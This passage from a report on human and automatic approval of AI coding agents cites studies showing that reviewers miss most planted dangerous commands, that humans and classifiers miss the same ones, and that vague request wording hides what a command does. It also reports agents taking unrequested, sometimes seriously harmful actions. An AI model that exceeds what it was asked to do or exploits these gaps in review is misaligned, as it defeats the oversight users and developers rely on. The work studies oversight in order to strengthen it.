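| Careless | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

To tell them apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people became less attentive over the session.

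The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The company also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for a classifier, a program that approves or blocks commands automatically. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six, or about 5%. People were thus especially likely to miss the commands that the classifier missed, and requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

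Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because plans arrive less often and are easier to understand. But a plan also gives users more to disagree about, and they can reject a harmless one because they prefer another approach. This comparison gives some support to asking principals to judge an accumulated result instead of hundreds of separate steps, though nobody planted bad plans to test how many users would notice them.

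Reviewers do better in some settings. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Her results imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these. They had only 18 requests to read, and the consequences were familiar.

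Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask, and people had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Writing a rule in advance therefore offers little protection if it only postpones the decision.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the task's importance, the possible consequences and the time they had. The researchers advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired or in a hurry.

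The wording of a request can also make careful review impossible. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do to their files.

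Some experienced users switch from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Watching can work well for edits that users can reverse, but an interruption comes too late once the agent has sent an email.

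Figures from automatic reviewers are also hard to interpret. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Nobody can tell whether that is too many or too few without knowing how many of the checked actions were harmful.

Developers could learn more by planting harmless imitations of bad proposals at random points in real work, with users' consent. They could also ask independent experts to judge samples of approved and rejected actions, and record how long users spend on each request and how often they later reverse an approval. Developers should separate approval rates for reversible and irreversible actions, because a mistaken approval matters more when nobody can undo the action.

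Anthropic has done part of this by having a model reassess sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not requested in 6.3% of sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, users normally chose the type of review, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Permissions that expire and approvals after the fact

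*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which each permission given to an agent expires after a set time. An agent that receives its task from another agent can use only the unexpired permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. Tallam built and tested the part that decides which permissions an agent can use, but not the complete system.

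An expiring permission, like a sunset clause, cannot undo what has already happened. It therefore suits a continuing arrangement, such as access to a customer database, better than a single payment.

Permissions that expire quickly can also make inattentive review worse. Suppose each of the five warehouse agents has eight permissions that expire every hour. Renewing them separately would take 320 approvals in an eight-hour day. The firms could instead put all 40 permissions into one document that expires at the end of the day, a software version of expiry as a block, so that they have only one renewal to read.

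In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) designs such a document, called a mandate. It states what an agent may do, for whom, under what conditions and until when. It can also cap totals, such as how much the agent may spend while the mandate lasts. The principal signs the mandate digitally and can withdraw it early. A separate program checks every action against the mandate and records the decision in a log that makes later alterations detectable.

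Mandato also lets the principal approve an action after the program has blocked it or referred it to a person. The principal does this by adding a signed record to the log, without changing earlier entries. This is narrower than ratification by the warehouse firms, because it covers one action at a time and does not compare an accumulated result with a baseline. The firms could instead sign a record of the baseline, each firm's result and the decision to keep or reject the result.

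The firms would still have to decide when to sign. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of once at the end. Confirmation just before a payment or an email would also let the firms stop it.

A signature proves who approved something but doesn't prove that they understood it. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to respond to requests and how often they abandon them, but *Mandato* is still being built and has no results. Its design also assumes a single authority. Racioppi leaves open how it would handle an agent whose principals belong to different organisations and set conflicting limits, as the five firms might.
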